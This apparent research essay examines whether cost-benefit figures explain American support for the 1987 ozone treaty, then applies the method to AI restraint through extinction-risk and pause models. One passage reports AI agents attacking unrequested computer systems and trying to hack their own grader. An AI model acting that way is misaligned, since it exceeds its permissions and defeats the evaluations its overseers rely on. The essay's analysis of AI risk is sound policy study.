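The CEA did not put a number on this, but by a rough calculation, even a small cost per person would reach its upper limit for the first two steps. If each of the roughly 243 million Americans in 1987 spent an extra $1 a year on hats and sunscreen indefinitely, the present value at a 2 percent discount rate would be about $12 billion, close to that limit. If the extra spending began only in 2027, it would reach the limit at about $2.40 per person a year. Neither figure includes the lost pleasure of going outside freely, and sunscreen would not protect crops or fish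 larvae.

### The dispute moves up to the President

On the day of the cabinet meeting, the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) circulated a memo arguing that it was too late to reverse the American position. The meeting ended without agreement. Negroponte told Secretary of State George Shultz on 29 May that the main objections came from the Interior Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) (*Ozone Negotiations*, 1987).

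The Interior Department wanted European countries and Japan to match the 1978 American ban on CFC sprays before anyone scheduled further cuts. According to Negroponte, the United States had proposed this four years earlier and other countries had refused. They pointed out that Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans, and that most of the long-lived CFCs already in the air came from American production. Negroponte thought reviving the demand would make the administration look less serious about ozone than the Europeans.

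On 1 June, Shultz wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the DPC. He argued that industry could absorb a 20 percent cut with existing products and that a further 30 percent cut, 8 to 12 years away, left the market enough time to find substitutes. He warned that a reversal would embarrass the United States abroad and might lead Congress or the courts to impose controls on American firms alone, which he considered the worst outcome for them. The EPA's estimate that the United States would gain even by acting alone came a year later. Shultz did not cite the CEA's figures. If the DPC could not agree, he wanted the President to decide without delay.

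Meese (1987) replied the next day that several council members had asked about the science, the effects of ozone loss, and "a study of predicted costs and benefits". The CEA had already done such a study, but the paper sent to the cabinet included only part of its result. The council arranged for Sprinkel to present a cost-benefit analysis at its next meeting, on 11 June.

Benedick, the chief negotiator, summarised the agencies' views on 9 June in a briefing for Deputy Secretary of State John Whitehead. Most accepted a freeze and a 20 percent cut that would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voted against it. Staff at OMB, Commerce, Energy "and possibly the Council of Economic Advisors" had questioned applying the same rule to the further 30 percent cut. The CEA had found that cut economically justified three weeks earlier, but Benedick was not sure it would support scheduling it.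 The Senate, by contrast, had just voted 80 to 2 for a treaty with a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50 percent.

On 18 June, the council met with the President. The talking points prepared for the meeting stated the CEA's position more strongly than in May. According to them, the CEA had at first doubted the need for regulation because environmentalists had too often raised false alarms, but had come to support a strong international agreement after studying the data. The economists saw a duty to later generations not to expose them to needless risks or weaken the economy they would inherit. The typed text has no death counts or dollar amounts, and does not distinguish between the 20 percent and 30 percent cuts. Reagan wrote in his diary that day, as the National Security Archive quotes him, "Right now I don't have the answers."

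### What Reagan chose

After the meeting, Reagan had to choose between options in a memo from the Domestic Policy Council. Its cost-benefit paragraph had no numbers either. The council reported that a freeze and a 20 percent cut were economically justified, and that further cuts were "also indicated in a majority of cases", depending on information that would come later. Reagan saw the memo on 24 June and initialled his choices. These were the main disputes:

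| Question | Reagan's choice | Agencies in favour | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the treaty takes effect | When the US delegation judges that enough producing and consuming countries have joined | State, EPA, Defense, Energy, Health | A fixed formula (Interior, Commerce, Justice, CEQ, OSTP) |
| Credit for the 1978 spray-can ban | Do not seek it | State, EPA, Justice, Health, Energy, Trade Representative | Seek it (Interior, CEQ, OSTP) |
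| 20 percent cut | Automatic unless two-thirds vote to stop it | State, EPA, Justice, CEQ, Health, Energy, Trade Representative; also Commerce and Defense, except for CFC-113 | Majority vote needed (Interior); no scheduled cut (OSTP) |
| Further 30 percent cut | Automatic unless two-thirds vote to stop it | State, EPA | Majority vote needed (Health, Justice, Energy, Defense, CEQ, Trade Representative); no scheduled cut (Commerce, Interior, OSTP) |

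The voting rule greatly affected whether the last cut would happen. In a treaty with 30 parties, 15 countries could block a cut that needed a majority by withholding their votes. If the cut was automatic, opponents would need 20 votes to stop it, so any 11 countries could save it. A company deciding whether to invest in substitutes could therefore be much more confident that CFCs would become scarce if the cut was automatic.

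In his book *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick wrote that the CEA's analysis "dismayed the revisionists and helped sway some administration officials" who had been watching from the sidelines. The agencies' written positions offer only limited support for this. According to a draft in the Reagan Library folder, most agencies had accepted a 20 percent cut by 15 May, the date of Moore's memo. In June, State and the EPA were still alone among the agencies in wanting the further 30 percent cut to be automatic. In his briefing of 9 June, Benedick thought Justice and the Trade Representative were leaning towards State's position, but both ended up preferring a majority vote. The analysis may still have changed individual officials' minds or weakened their opposition to the treaty.

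Benedick credited the outcome mostly to Shultz's interventions behind the scenes. Whitehead, acting for Shultz, had also written to the President's chief of staff on 18 June with State's preferred choices on each question in the memo.

Reagan initialled every option that State and the EPA supported, as the National Security Archive reports. The Archive overstates the case when it adds that he rejected every option Interior supported. Interior was on the winning side wherever the council was unanimous, including on the freeze, and it also supported the trade restrictions that Reagan approved against countries outside the treaty.

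The White House sent out Reagan's instructions on 25 June (White House 1987). The delegation was to seek a freeze, a 20 percent cut four years after the treaty took effect and a further 30 percent cut about four years after that. Both cuts would follow a scientific review and be automatic unless two-thirds of the parties voted to reverse them. In one concession to opponents, Reagan expected the treaty to take effect only when well above a majority of the major producing and consuming countries had joined.

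The instructions contain no death counts, dollar values or ratios. The nearest thing to a cost-benefit argument is a statement from the options memo that a freeze would achieve "a majority of the health and environmental benefits" of keeping the ozone layer. This statement is consistent with the CEA's and the EPA's estimates, but on its own it is a better argument for the freeze than for the 30 percent cut that State and the EPA had won. In July, Whitehead reported that the European Community's stance was encouraging Japan and the Soviet Union to resist large cuts, but the treaty signed in September still required countries to halve their CFC use.

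## Whether the figures explain American support for the treaty

Reagan's instructions of June 1987 contained no figures, but in a prominent account of American policy, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein argues that costs and benefits to the United States explain it. He thinks the country backed the Montreal Protocol because the benefits seemed far larger than the costs, and refused the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, because the reverse seemed true.

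### The comparison with Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level over the period 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The United States signed the protocol in 1998 but never ratified it.

Sunstein takes his Kyoto figures from *Warming the World*, a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table shows them beside the EPA's figures for ozone. Amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars for Montreal and billions of 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

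| For the United States | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the treaty | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs of the treaty | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefits of the treaty | 3,554 | −313 |
| Net benefits of making the same cuts alone | 1,352 | −325 |

The Kyoto benefits are small because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Its limits were mild, and much of the future growth in emissions would come from countries without targets. The $325 billion cost assumes that the countries with targets could trade emission permits with each other. Worldwide trading would lower the cost to $91 billion, still more than seven times the benefits, and without trading it would be $852 billion. The last figure in the table rests on Sunstein's own assumption that American cuts alone would bring Americans no benefit.

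The comparison between the ozone and climate treaties is meant to hold most things constant while the balance of costs and benefits changes. Both problems involve long-lived gases, harm to later generations and a large American share of emissions. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong ozone treaty in 1987. Ten years later it voted 95 to 0 to ask President Clinton not to accept a climate treaty that would harm the economy or leave developing countries without commitments. If party politics decided such questions, Reagan should have refused the ozone treaty, and an administration with Al Gore as vice president should have embraced the climate treaty. European governments moved the other way, from caution on ozone to support for limits on greenhouse gases, so a general European preference for environmental rules doesn't explain the pattern either.

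Sunstein acknowledges that two cases are a weak basis for general conclusions. The cases also differ in ways that are hard to separate from the figures, since a cheap treaty meets less opposition from industry and requires less of consumers. The comparison therefore can't show whether a government was following its economists or its manufacturers.

Sunstein thinks formal analysis played a real part inside the Reagan administration, and that elsewhere a rough sense of costs and benefits was enough. This is easier to believe than a claim that senators read economic models, but it is harder to test, because almost any popular policy can be described afterwards as one whose benefits seemed to exceed its costs.

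Sunstein raises another objection himself. On his figures, the ozone treaty was good for the whole world as well as for the United States, while Kyoto would have left the world about $120 billion to $240 billion worse off. So a government that cared equally about everyone on earth would have made the same two choices. Sunstein replies that the CEA's economists counted only American costs and benefits. Moore's memo of May 1987 supports this on the benefits, since the deaths in it are American.

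But "self-interest" has to be understood broadly here, because nearly all of those deaths would have been among people not yet born. Stephen DeCanio, an economist on the CEA's staff at the time, writes in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) that people in the administration recognised before the signing that ethical judgments about risk and fairness between generations were essential. Sunstein concedes in a footnote that a low discount rate suggests some altruism towards later Americans.

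### Objections to the Kyoto figures

Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who was a government official from 1992 to 2001, replied to Sunstein in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008). He argued that cost-benefit figures for climate change were too unreliable to use and had not shaped American policy on Kyoto.

Magraw pointed out that climate forecasts were much more uncertain than ozone forecasts. Nobody knew how clouds would respond to warming, how much carbon the oceans could hold or whether the Gulf Stream might stop. Many of the likely losses, such as damage to cultures and ecosystems, had no sensible price. Kyoto was also meant as a first step, because developing countries had refused to accept targets until rich countries showed they would cut their own emissions. An analysis of Kyoto alone therefore left out whatever later treaties might achieve. Sunstein mentions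 this possibility but sets it aside.

Cost-benefit analysis can take account of externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. The EPA did this when it put a value on skin cancer from CFCs. Magraw wrote that such analysis can't include externalities because it relies mainly on market prices, which is wrong, at least as a general claim. More importantly, showing that the climate estimates were poor doesn't show that officials ignored them, because unreliable figures can still persuade people.

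Magraw's testimony about what happened inside the government is more relevant. In his experience, no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in Kyoto policy. Agencies took positions that suited their mandates, Congress was hostile to regulation, and the administration of George W. Bush disliked binding treaties. He also reported that in 2001 one of his staff asked Bush why he wouldn't sign Kyoto, and Bush answered, "It wouldn't be cool." Magraw heard this from three people who were there, though they differed on the exact words. Such an offhand remark is consistent with almost any reason for refusing.

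Magraw's account fits the Bush years better than it fits the Senate's 95–0 vote, when Clinton was president and no Democrat dissented. The senators said they were worried about harm to the economy and the lack of commitments from developing countries, which roughly correspond to Sunstein's high costs and low benefits. Magraw correctly noted that the Senate never voted on Kyoto itself, because no president submitted it. He joined the government almost five years after Reagan's decision on ozone, so his testimony can weaken only the Kyoto half of the comparison with Montreal.

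Peter Orszag, director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague Terry Dinan accepted in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, another 2008 reply, that perceived domestic costs and benefits matter. But they doubted that Sunstein's remedies would meet his own test. He had suggested drawing China into a climate treaty by giving it generous emission permits that it could sell. They wrote that this would improve the bargain for China by transferring income from countries such as the United States. If Americans accept only treaties whose domestic benefits exceed the domestic costs, such an offer makes their agreement less likely.

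They also thought his figures gave too little weight to catastrophe. Nordhaus and Boyer used a survey of experts to estimate the chance that warming of 2.5°C would destroy a quarter of world income. Their model converted this chance into a much smaller but certain loss and divided it among countries. Orszag and Dinan preferred to think of emission cuts as insurance. A family may sensibly insure its house even though the premiums cost more than the average payout, because it could not bear losing the house.

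Sunstein can answer that his claim is about what officials believed, not about what the right figures were. In the shorter version of his article, to which both replies respond, he agrees that attention to catastrophe would change the calculation. The insurance argument is weaker for Kyoto than for climate policy in general, since a treaty that lowers temperatures by 0.03°C provides little protection unless stronger ones follow. The estimated benefits would have to be 27 times as large to equal the cost of $325 billion.

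Insurance does, however, describe the early American case on ozone well. In 1985, according to Sunstein, American officials argued for quick action because ozone might suddenly collapse. Negroponte made a similar argument the next year when he called for a margin of safety.

### Figures that came after the decisions

The EPA's table, which Sunstein calls a contemporaneous account of costs and benefits, comes from the final RIA of August 1988. The Senate had approved the treaty on 14 March 1988, and Reagan had signed the instrument of ratification by early April. The table therefore came too late to have caused the American decision to negotiate or the decision to ratify.

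The same mixing of dates affects the number of deaths. Sunstein writes that both the EPA and the CEA expected more than 5 million deaths from skin cancer by 2165. That matches the EPA's 1988 projection, which is about 5.2 million when it includes people born after 2075. Moore's memo of May 1987 put the number of deaths prevented by the whole package of controls at about 1.07 million. The CEA may have counted deaths over a longer period elsewhere, because the Domestic Policy Council's memo to Reagan mentions an analysis of deaths through 2165, though it gives no total.

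Sunstein also writes that the CEA found the costs of controls to be far lower than expected. But Moore took his costs from existing industry and EPA estimates, and found that the benefits were much larger than these costs.

The Kyoto figures have a similar problem, because Nordhaus and Boyer published their book three years after the Senate's vote, though before Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. Other estimates were available, but they varied so widely that politicians could easily choose one that supported what they already wanted. An early Clinton administration analysis put the increase in an average family's energy bill at $70 to $110 a year by 2010, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein considers the industry study's figures wildly inflated.

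American policy on ozone began to shift well before the CEA became involved. In 1982, members of the American delegation said they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The United States began to support international controls in 1983, apparently in part because William Ruckelshaus had replaced Ann Gorsuch as head of the EPA. It asked other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans, as it had already done, so the proposal would have cost Americans little or nothing.

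Reiner Grundmann, a professor of science and technology studies, rejects Sunstein's explanation in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), a guest post on the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr.'s blog. He was responding to a *New York Times* article in which Sunstein, according to Physics Today's *Does Reagan’s cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012), held up Reagan's decision as an example for Republicans on climate change. Grundmann argues from the early history that cost-benefit analysis did not play a decisive role. He says a coalition of atmospheric scientists, the EPA, the State Department and other bodies won the treaty despite resistance from the White House.

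Grundmann is right about where the policy came from, but "the White House" was divided. The CEA was part of it, and Reagan sided with State and the EPA against nine other agencies on the final 30 percent cut. Grundmann relies heavily on Benedick's history of the negotiations, yet Benedick called the CEA's study "a major break" in the dispute.

### What European governments calculated

If national costs and benefits explain American enthusiasm, they should also explain why the European Community preferred a freeze. Sunstein offers some reasons. Britain earned foreign exchange from exporting CFCs, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. A ban on CFC sprays would also have cost Britain more than the United States, which already had one.

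But neither Sunstein nor any of these critics cites a European government's study comparable to the CEA's or the EPA's. Sunstein allows that the Europeans may not have understood their own costs and benefits accurately. The closest figures in his article are worldwide estimates, based on a 1997 Canadian study, of about $1.1 trillion in benefits up to 2060 and $235 billion in costs. These estimates are not specific to Europe, and they came ten years too late to influence the negotiations.

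This is a serious gap in the argument. Western Europeans were rich, mostly light-skinned and lived largely at latitudes where models predicted above-average ozone losses. A study using the EPA's methods would probably have found that the benefits of a treaty with deep cuts far exceeded the costs for them too. If so, governments with similar interests took opposite positions, and something other than those interests must explain the difference. Perhaps only the Americans had done the calculation, or perhaps ICI had more influence in London than CFC producers had in Washington.

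By 1990 the European Community supported a complete phase-out. Sunstein connects Britain's change of position with public opinion and with ICI's realisation that it could profit from substitutes. Grundmann points to the election of Greens to the German parliament and to the "greening of Margaret Thatcher". Neither mentions a new comparison of costs and benefits. If a European study from 1986 or 1987 were found, it would help to settle the matter. It would support Sunstein if it concluded that deep cuts weren't worth their cost, and would count against him if it favoured them and ministers ignored it.

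### Other reasons to want a treaty

Several other explanations fit the decision to seek a treaty, but it is harder to explain why the United States held out for 50 percent cuts when a freeze would have been easier to get.

The threat of controls imposed by the courts or Congress explains well the general decision to support a treaty. The Domestic Policy Council repeated Shultz's warning about this threat in the memo to Reagan. A treaty looked more attractive than controls on American firms alone, even to someone who put no dollar value on the deaths. But a treaty that only froze CFC use would also have put American firms and their foreign competitors under the same rules.

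The interests of American industry are limited as an explanation in the same way. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, publicly supported an international freeze in 1986 and wanted as many countries as possible to join. Its reasons remain unclear. It may have worried about its public image or seen a chance to sell substitutes, which some Europeans suspected American companies had already developed in secret. Yet the Commerce Department opposed scheduling the final cut. Industry's role would look much larger if company records showed that, before November 1986, DuPont had privately urged American officials to seek deep cuts.

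Congress pressed for deep cuts, but the Senate's 1987 resolution urged Reagan to keep to the "original position" of the United States. The resolution can help explain why that position survived, but not where it came from. The Antarctic ozone losses were reported in 1985, early enough to have influenced the position. But European governments also knew about the losses and remained cautious, so the losses alone can't explain why the American and European positions differed.

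By June 1987 all of these pressures were acting at once, so dates alone can't show which ones changed officials' minds. Notes or letters in which officials explained their reasons would be better evidence, especially on the 30 percent cut, because the agencies already agreed on a freeze.

### Creating, protecting and justifying the position

The idea that the figures explain American support combines three claims: that cost-benefit analysis created the American position, that it protected the position from reversal, and that it justified the position afterwards.

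The documents contradict the claim that the cost-benefit analysis created the American position on the treaty. American diplomats had authority to seek cuts of up to 95 percent nearly six months before Moore wrote his memo. The EPA's forecasts of illness and death, which did not compare benefits with costs, may have had some influence in 1986, while the agency was preparing its draft risk assessment.

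Reasonable evidence supports the claim that the CEA's analysis helped protect the position. Council members had asked for costs and benefits, and the council then told Reagan that the first steps were economically justified. Opponents of the treaty could no longer expect the economists to take their side. The CEA was also credible to sceptics because it had at first doubted the need for regulation. Benedick and DeCanio both wrote that economic arguments mattered, although both had worked on the winning side and DeCanio had belonged to the CEA.

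It is less clear how far the analysis protected the proposed controls. Its case was strongest for the freeze and the 20 percent cut, which were in the least danger, and it did not lead any other agency to support an automatic 30 percent cut. It may still have influenced Reagan's decision on the final cut. The National Security Archive argues that it "must have" played a major role, but this is an inference. The Archive calls what happened between the meeting of 18 June and Reagan's approval on 24 June "something of a mystery". It mentions Shultz's interventions and the political weakness of Reagan and his conservative advisers during the Iran-Contra hearings on secret arms sales to Iran. The White House deliberately did not publicise the decision. The best evidence of the CEA's influence would be a record of what Sprinkel told the council on 11 June and of how Reagan responded to the economic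 argument on 18 June.

The final regulatory impact analysis fits the claim that the figures justified the policy afterwards, because the EPA prepared it for the rule that carried out a treaty the United States had already ratified. Its estimate that Americans would gain even by acting alone is evidence about the country's interests in 1987, but not about why Reagan supported the treaty.

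## Cost-benefit arguments for restraint in AI

Governments and companies now face a comparable choice about artificial intelligence (AI), with much less agreement on the size of the danger. The economist Charles Jones sees two worst cases: someone could use AI to engineer a supervirus, or a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps without malice (Gilson 2026). Jones and others have weighed that danger against AI's benefits, using the same kind of monetary value of life that the EPA applied to skin cancer deaths. In some of their calculations, the benefits justify a one-in-three chance of extinction, while in others they do not justify a chance of one in 300.

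### How much risk the benefits would justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, another year of AI brings an expected loss worth 6 percent of consumption (1 percent × 6) and a gain of 10 percent, so society should continue using it. If the risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent and society should stop at once.

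How long to go on depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling that no amount of wealth can pass. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and much faster when γ is high. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption:

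| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Jones calls his two yearly risks "completely made up". Yet if γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years under one of them and not at all under the other.

His second model has a single risk, which comes when society adopts AI. Adoption raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

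| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Medical progress matters so much because a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe. Extra consumption soon adds little, and even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9 percent limit only to 7.1 percent.

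A lower discount rate always strengthened the case for CFC controls, but in Jones's model it can weaken the case for restraint in AI. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings no medical gains. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

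These limits come from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, much as the EPA compared controls with never imposing any. A country that waits five years loses only those five years of medical progress. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered. A blog post that extends his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, looks at how long a pause should last. In August 2025 its author reported a coding error in those results, and the corrected results favour a pause in some cases.

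Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious. They assume that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year, set γ at 1.5, and conclude that a planner should develop AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. Faster growth and a lower γ should both make a planner more willing to accept risk, so the gap between this limit and Jones's 4.9 percent must come from other assumptions, perhaps about how much better it is to be alive than dead.

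### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In a later paper, Jones took the development of AI for granted. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. His main case has these inputs:

- a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, about ten years from now;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
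- spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- a life is worth $10 million, about 180 times an American's yearly consumption of $56,000;
- only people alive today count.

In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of inputs. The best share of GDP averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

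The inputs don't seem to support figures this large. Spending 15.8 percent for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 a person, but at $10 million a life, a 0.33 percentage point fall in risk is worth only $33,000. The model treats the decade as one period but measures the value of life in years of consumption. As a result, it appears to include the safety benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

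In this model, charging for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's 15.8 percent is the right answer for a 10 percent risk. For a 5 percent risk, the answer is 8.3 percent of GDP, the figure he gives for a 0.5 percent risk. At a 1 percent risk the best amount is zero, and spending is justified only when the risk is above about 2.4 percent. If society also values one future generation as large as the present one, however, a 1 percent risk justifies spending a little under 3 percent of GDP. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still reports that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios with no weight on future generations.

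The answer therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe and how much safety money can buy. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those estimates would justify very heavy spending even after the correction. But if spending a year's GDP removed only a fifth of the removable risk, as in one of Jones's tests, the spending would not be worthwhile unless the risk exceeded about 7 percent. Nobody has measured this input, and it is hard to see how anyone could soon.

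His simpler argument avoids the problem with units. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person. Removing the whole risk could be worth at most this much, and a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much. Growiec and Prettner estimate that a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year, even at the low risks some sceptics accept, but this estimate is also for eliminating the risk entirely.

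### A break-even calculation

Officials can avoid choosing a probability by asking how large a fall in risk would justify a given cost:

fall in probability needed = cost ÷ (population × value of a statistical life)

According to Jones, US agencies value each life saved at about $10 million or more. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion, so spending that much for a year breaks even if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.0085 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000.

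Slowing AI down also postpones its benefits. If AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, as Jones assumed in 2023, a one-year pause would leave people about 7 percent poorer in every later year than they would have been. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, that loss is worth about eight months of today's consumption, or $37,000 a person. To be worthwhile, the pause would need to lower the risk by 0.37 percentage points.

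If AI would also halve the death rate, delaying it by a year would add half a percentage point to each person's risk of dying from ordinary causes, or about 1.7 million American deaths. This raises the break-even point to 0.87 percentage points, a hundred times the break-even point for spending 1 percent of GDP.

These results assume that the policy achieves the full effect possible if all countries act together. One country acting alone may achieve only a share of that effect, and the required fall in risk rises in proportion. The middle column of results below uses a share of 38 percent, which is the share of the treaty's benefits that American CFC cuts alone would have produced, and the last column uses 10 percent. Each entry is the fall in risk, in percentage points, that the policy would have to achieve if every country adopted it.

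| Cost to the United States | All countries act | US alone, 38% of the effect | US alone, 10% of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of GDP for a year | 0.0085 | 0.022 | 0.085 |
| A year's delay in faster growth | 0.37 | 0.96 | 3.7 |
| A year's delay in faster growth and medical progress | 0.87 | 2.3 | 8.7 |

If the total risk is 5 percent, the researchers' lower median, a worldwide pause of a year would have to remove about a sixth of it to break even in the last row. If the United States paused alone and achieved 38 percent of the effect, its pause would break even only if a worldwide one could remove nearly half the risk. If the American pause achieved only 10 percent of the effect, its costs would exceed its benefits even if a worldwide pause could remove all the risk.

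The delay figures depend on AI being as useful as Jones assumes. If AI adds little to growth or health, little is lost by pausing. But a weaker AI would probably be less dangerous too, so an official cannot simply combine the lowest estimate of the benefits with the highest estimate of the risk.

### How AI differs from CFCs

Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost activity and killed about 0.3 percent of its people. A comparison with CFCs gives supporters of restraint in AI a weaker argument, because the AI case lacks several features that made CFC controls attractive.

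The EPA had patient data relating ultraviolet exposure to disease. The coefficients were uncertain, but it was well established that more ultraviolet light meant more skin cancer. The equivalent for AI would be an estimate of how far the risk of catastrophe falls for each month of delay or each billion dollars of safety research. Surveys of researchers collect opinions about the total risk, not about how much these measures would reduce it. Even the direction of the relation is open to dispute. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that earlier economists assumed a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from ours, would harm people, without examining its incentives to help or harm them.

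Accidents provide some evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that such behaviour happens, but estimating the probability of mass death also requires forecasting how capable the next systems will be and how well their makers will control them.

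AI also mostly lacks cheap substitutes. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but nothing else does what a more capable AI would do. The nearest substitute is the AI people already have. A slowdown that applies only to new models would leave existing ones in use, so customers would keep present services but lose future improvements. They would lose much less than under a ban, though the loss would still be large if the improvements include cures. Amodei himself thinks that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

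Cost-benefit analysis gives more weight to deaths from an AI catastrophe than it gave to deaths from CFCs, because the AI deaths could come much sooner. Nearly all the deaths that CFC controls would prevent were among people not yet born, whereas an AI catastrophe within ten or twenty years would kill the people who are deciding now. If the value of preventing a death is held constant and discounted at 6 percent a year, a death ten years away keeps more than half its weight, while a death in 2075, discounted to the 1980s, keeps about half of one percent. A government would therefore have reason to pay for AI safety even if it ignored later generations.

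The value of a statistical life is estimated from small, separate risks. The formula treats a 1 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 1 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, and would therefore accept less risk than his models imply.

### Whether delay helps if others continue

A kilogram of CFCs that Americans did not release could not destroy ozone, whatever other countries did. By 2050, American cuts alone would have delayed the damage by about nine years. Unlike the damage from CFCs, the danger from AI is not the sum of each developer's contribution. If it comes mainly from the world's most advanced system, a country that stops development only delays the danger until someone else builds the same system.

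The value of a delay also depends on its timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses at different points during a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities. A month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard, the paper's running total of risk, by 0.117. Later pauses help less, and from about month 16 a pause does more harm than good, because it prolongs exposure to an AI model that is already dangerous when there is little further risk left to prevent. If developers move computing power into safety research during the pause, the first month lowers the hazard by 0.255, more than twice as much. If they use all of it to run existing models, they learn at half the usual speed.

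Amodei, by contrast, thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* allows that a later pause can be worth more than an early one if stronger models make safety research more productive. The case for a pause in any particular year depends on which effect is larger, which is an empirical question.

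Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In November he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the 60-day version into a forecasting model and found that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. Anthropic's own 14-day version would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results come from a single model, but the waiting period would not provide even one extra year unless that model underestimates the delay by a factor of three or more.

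In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, the United States acting alone can achieve only a small part of the benefit, as in the last column of the table above.

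Acting alone could even increase the risk. In an invented example, a year's pause by every country would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, and an American pause alone would lower it by 0.5. But the American pause would also have a 20 percent chance of putting a less careful developer in the lead, whose AI would be 4 points riskier. That adds 0.8 points, so the American pause would raise the total risk by 0.3. This could not easily have happened with CFCs, because foreign CFCs were no worse for the ozone layer than American ones, and foreign factories would have had to replace about 98 percent of the American cuts before the costs of controls exceeded the benefits.

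If two countries both see the choice this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which the United States did not face over CFCs. The way out is an agreement that lets each verify the other's compliance. Without one, the argument for a country to hold back alone depends on the size of its lead, how careful its rivals are, and whether they would hold back too.

### The dispute over slowing down in 2026

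The public debate over AI restraint in 2026 was mostly about rivals and time, and hardly at all about the value of a life. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He proposed a slowdown in three steps: independent evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

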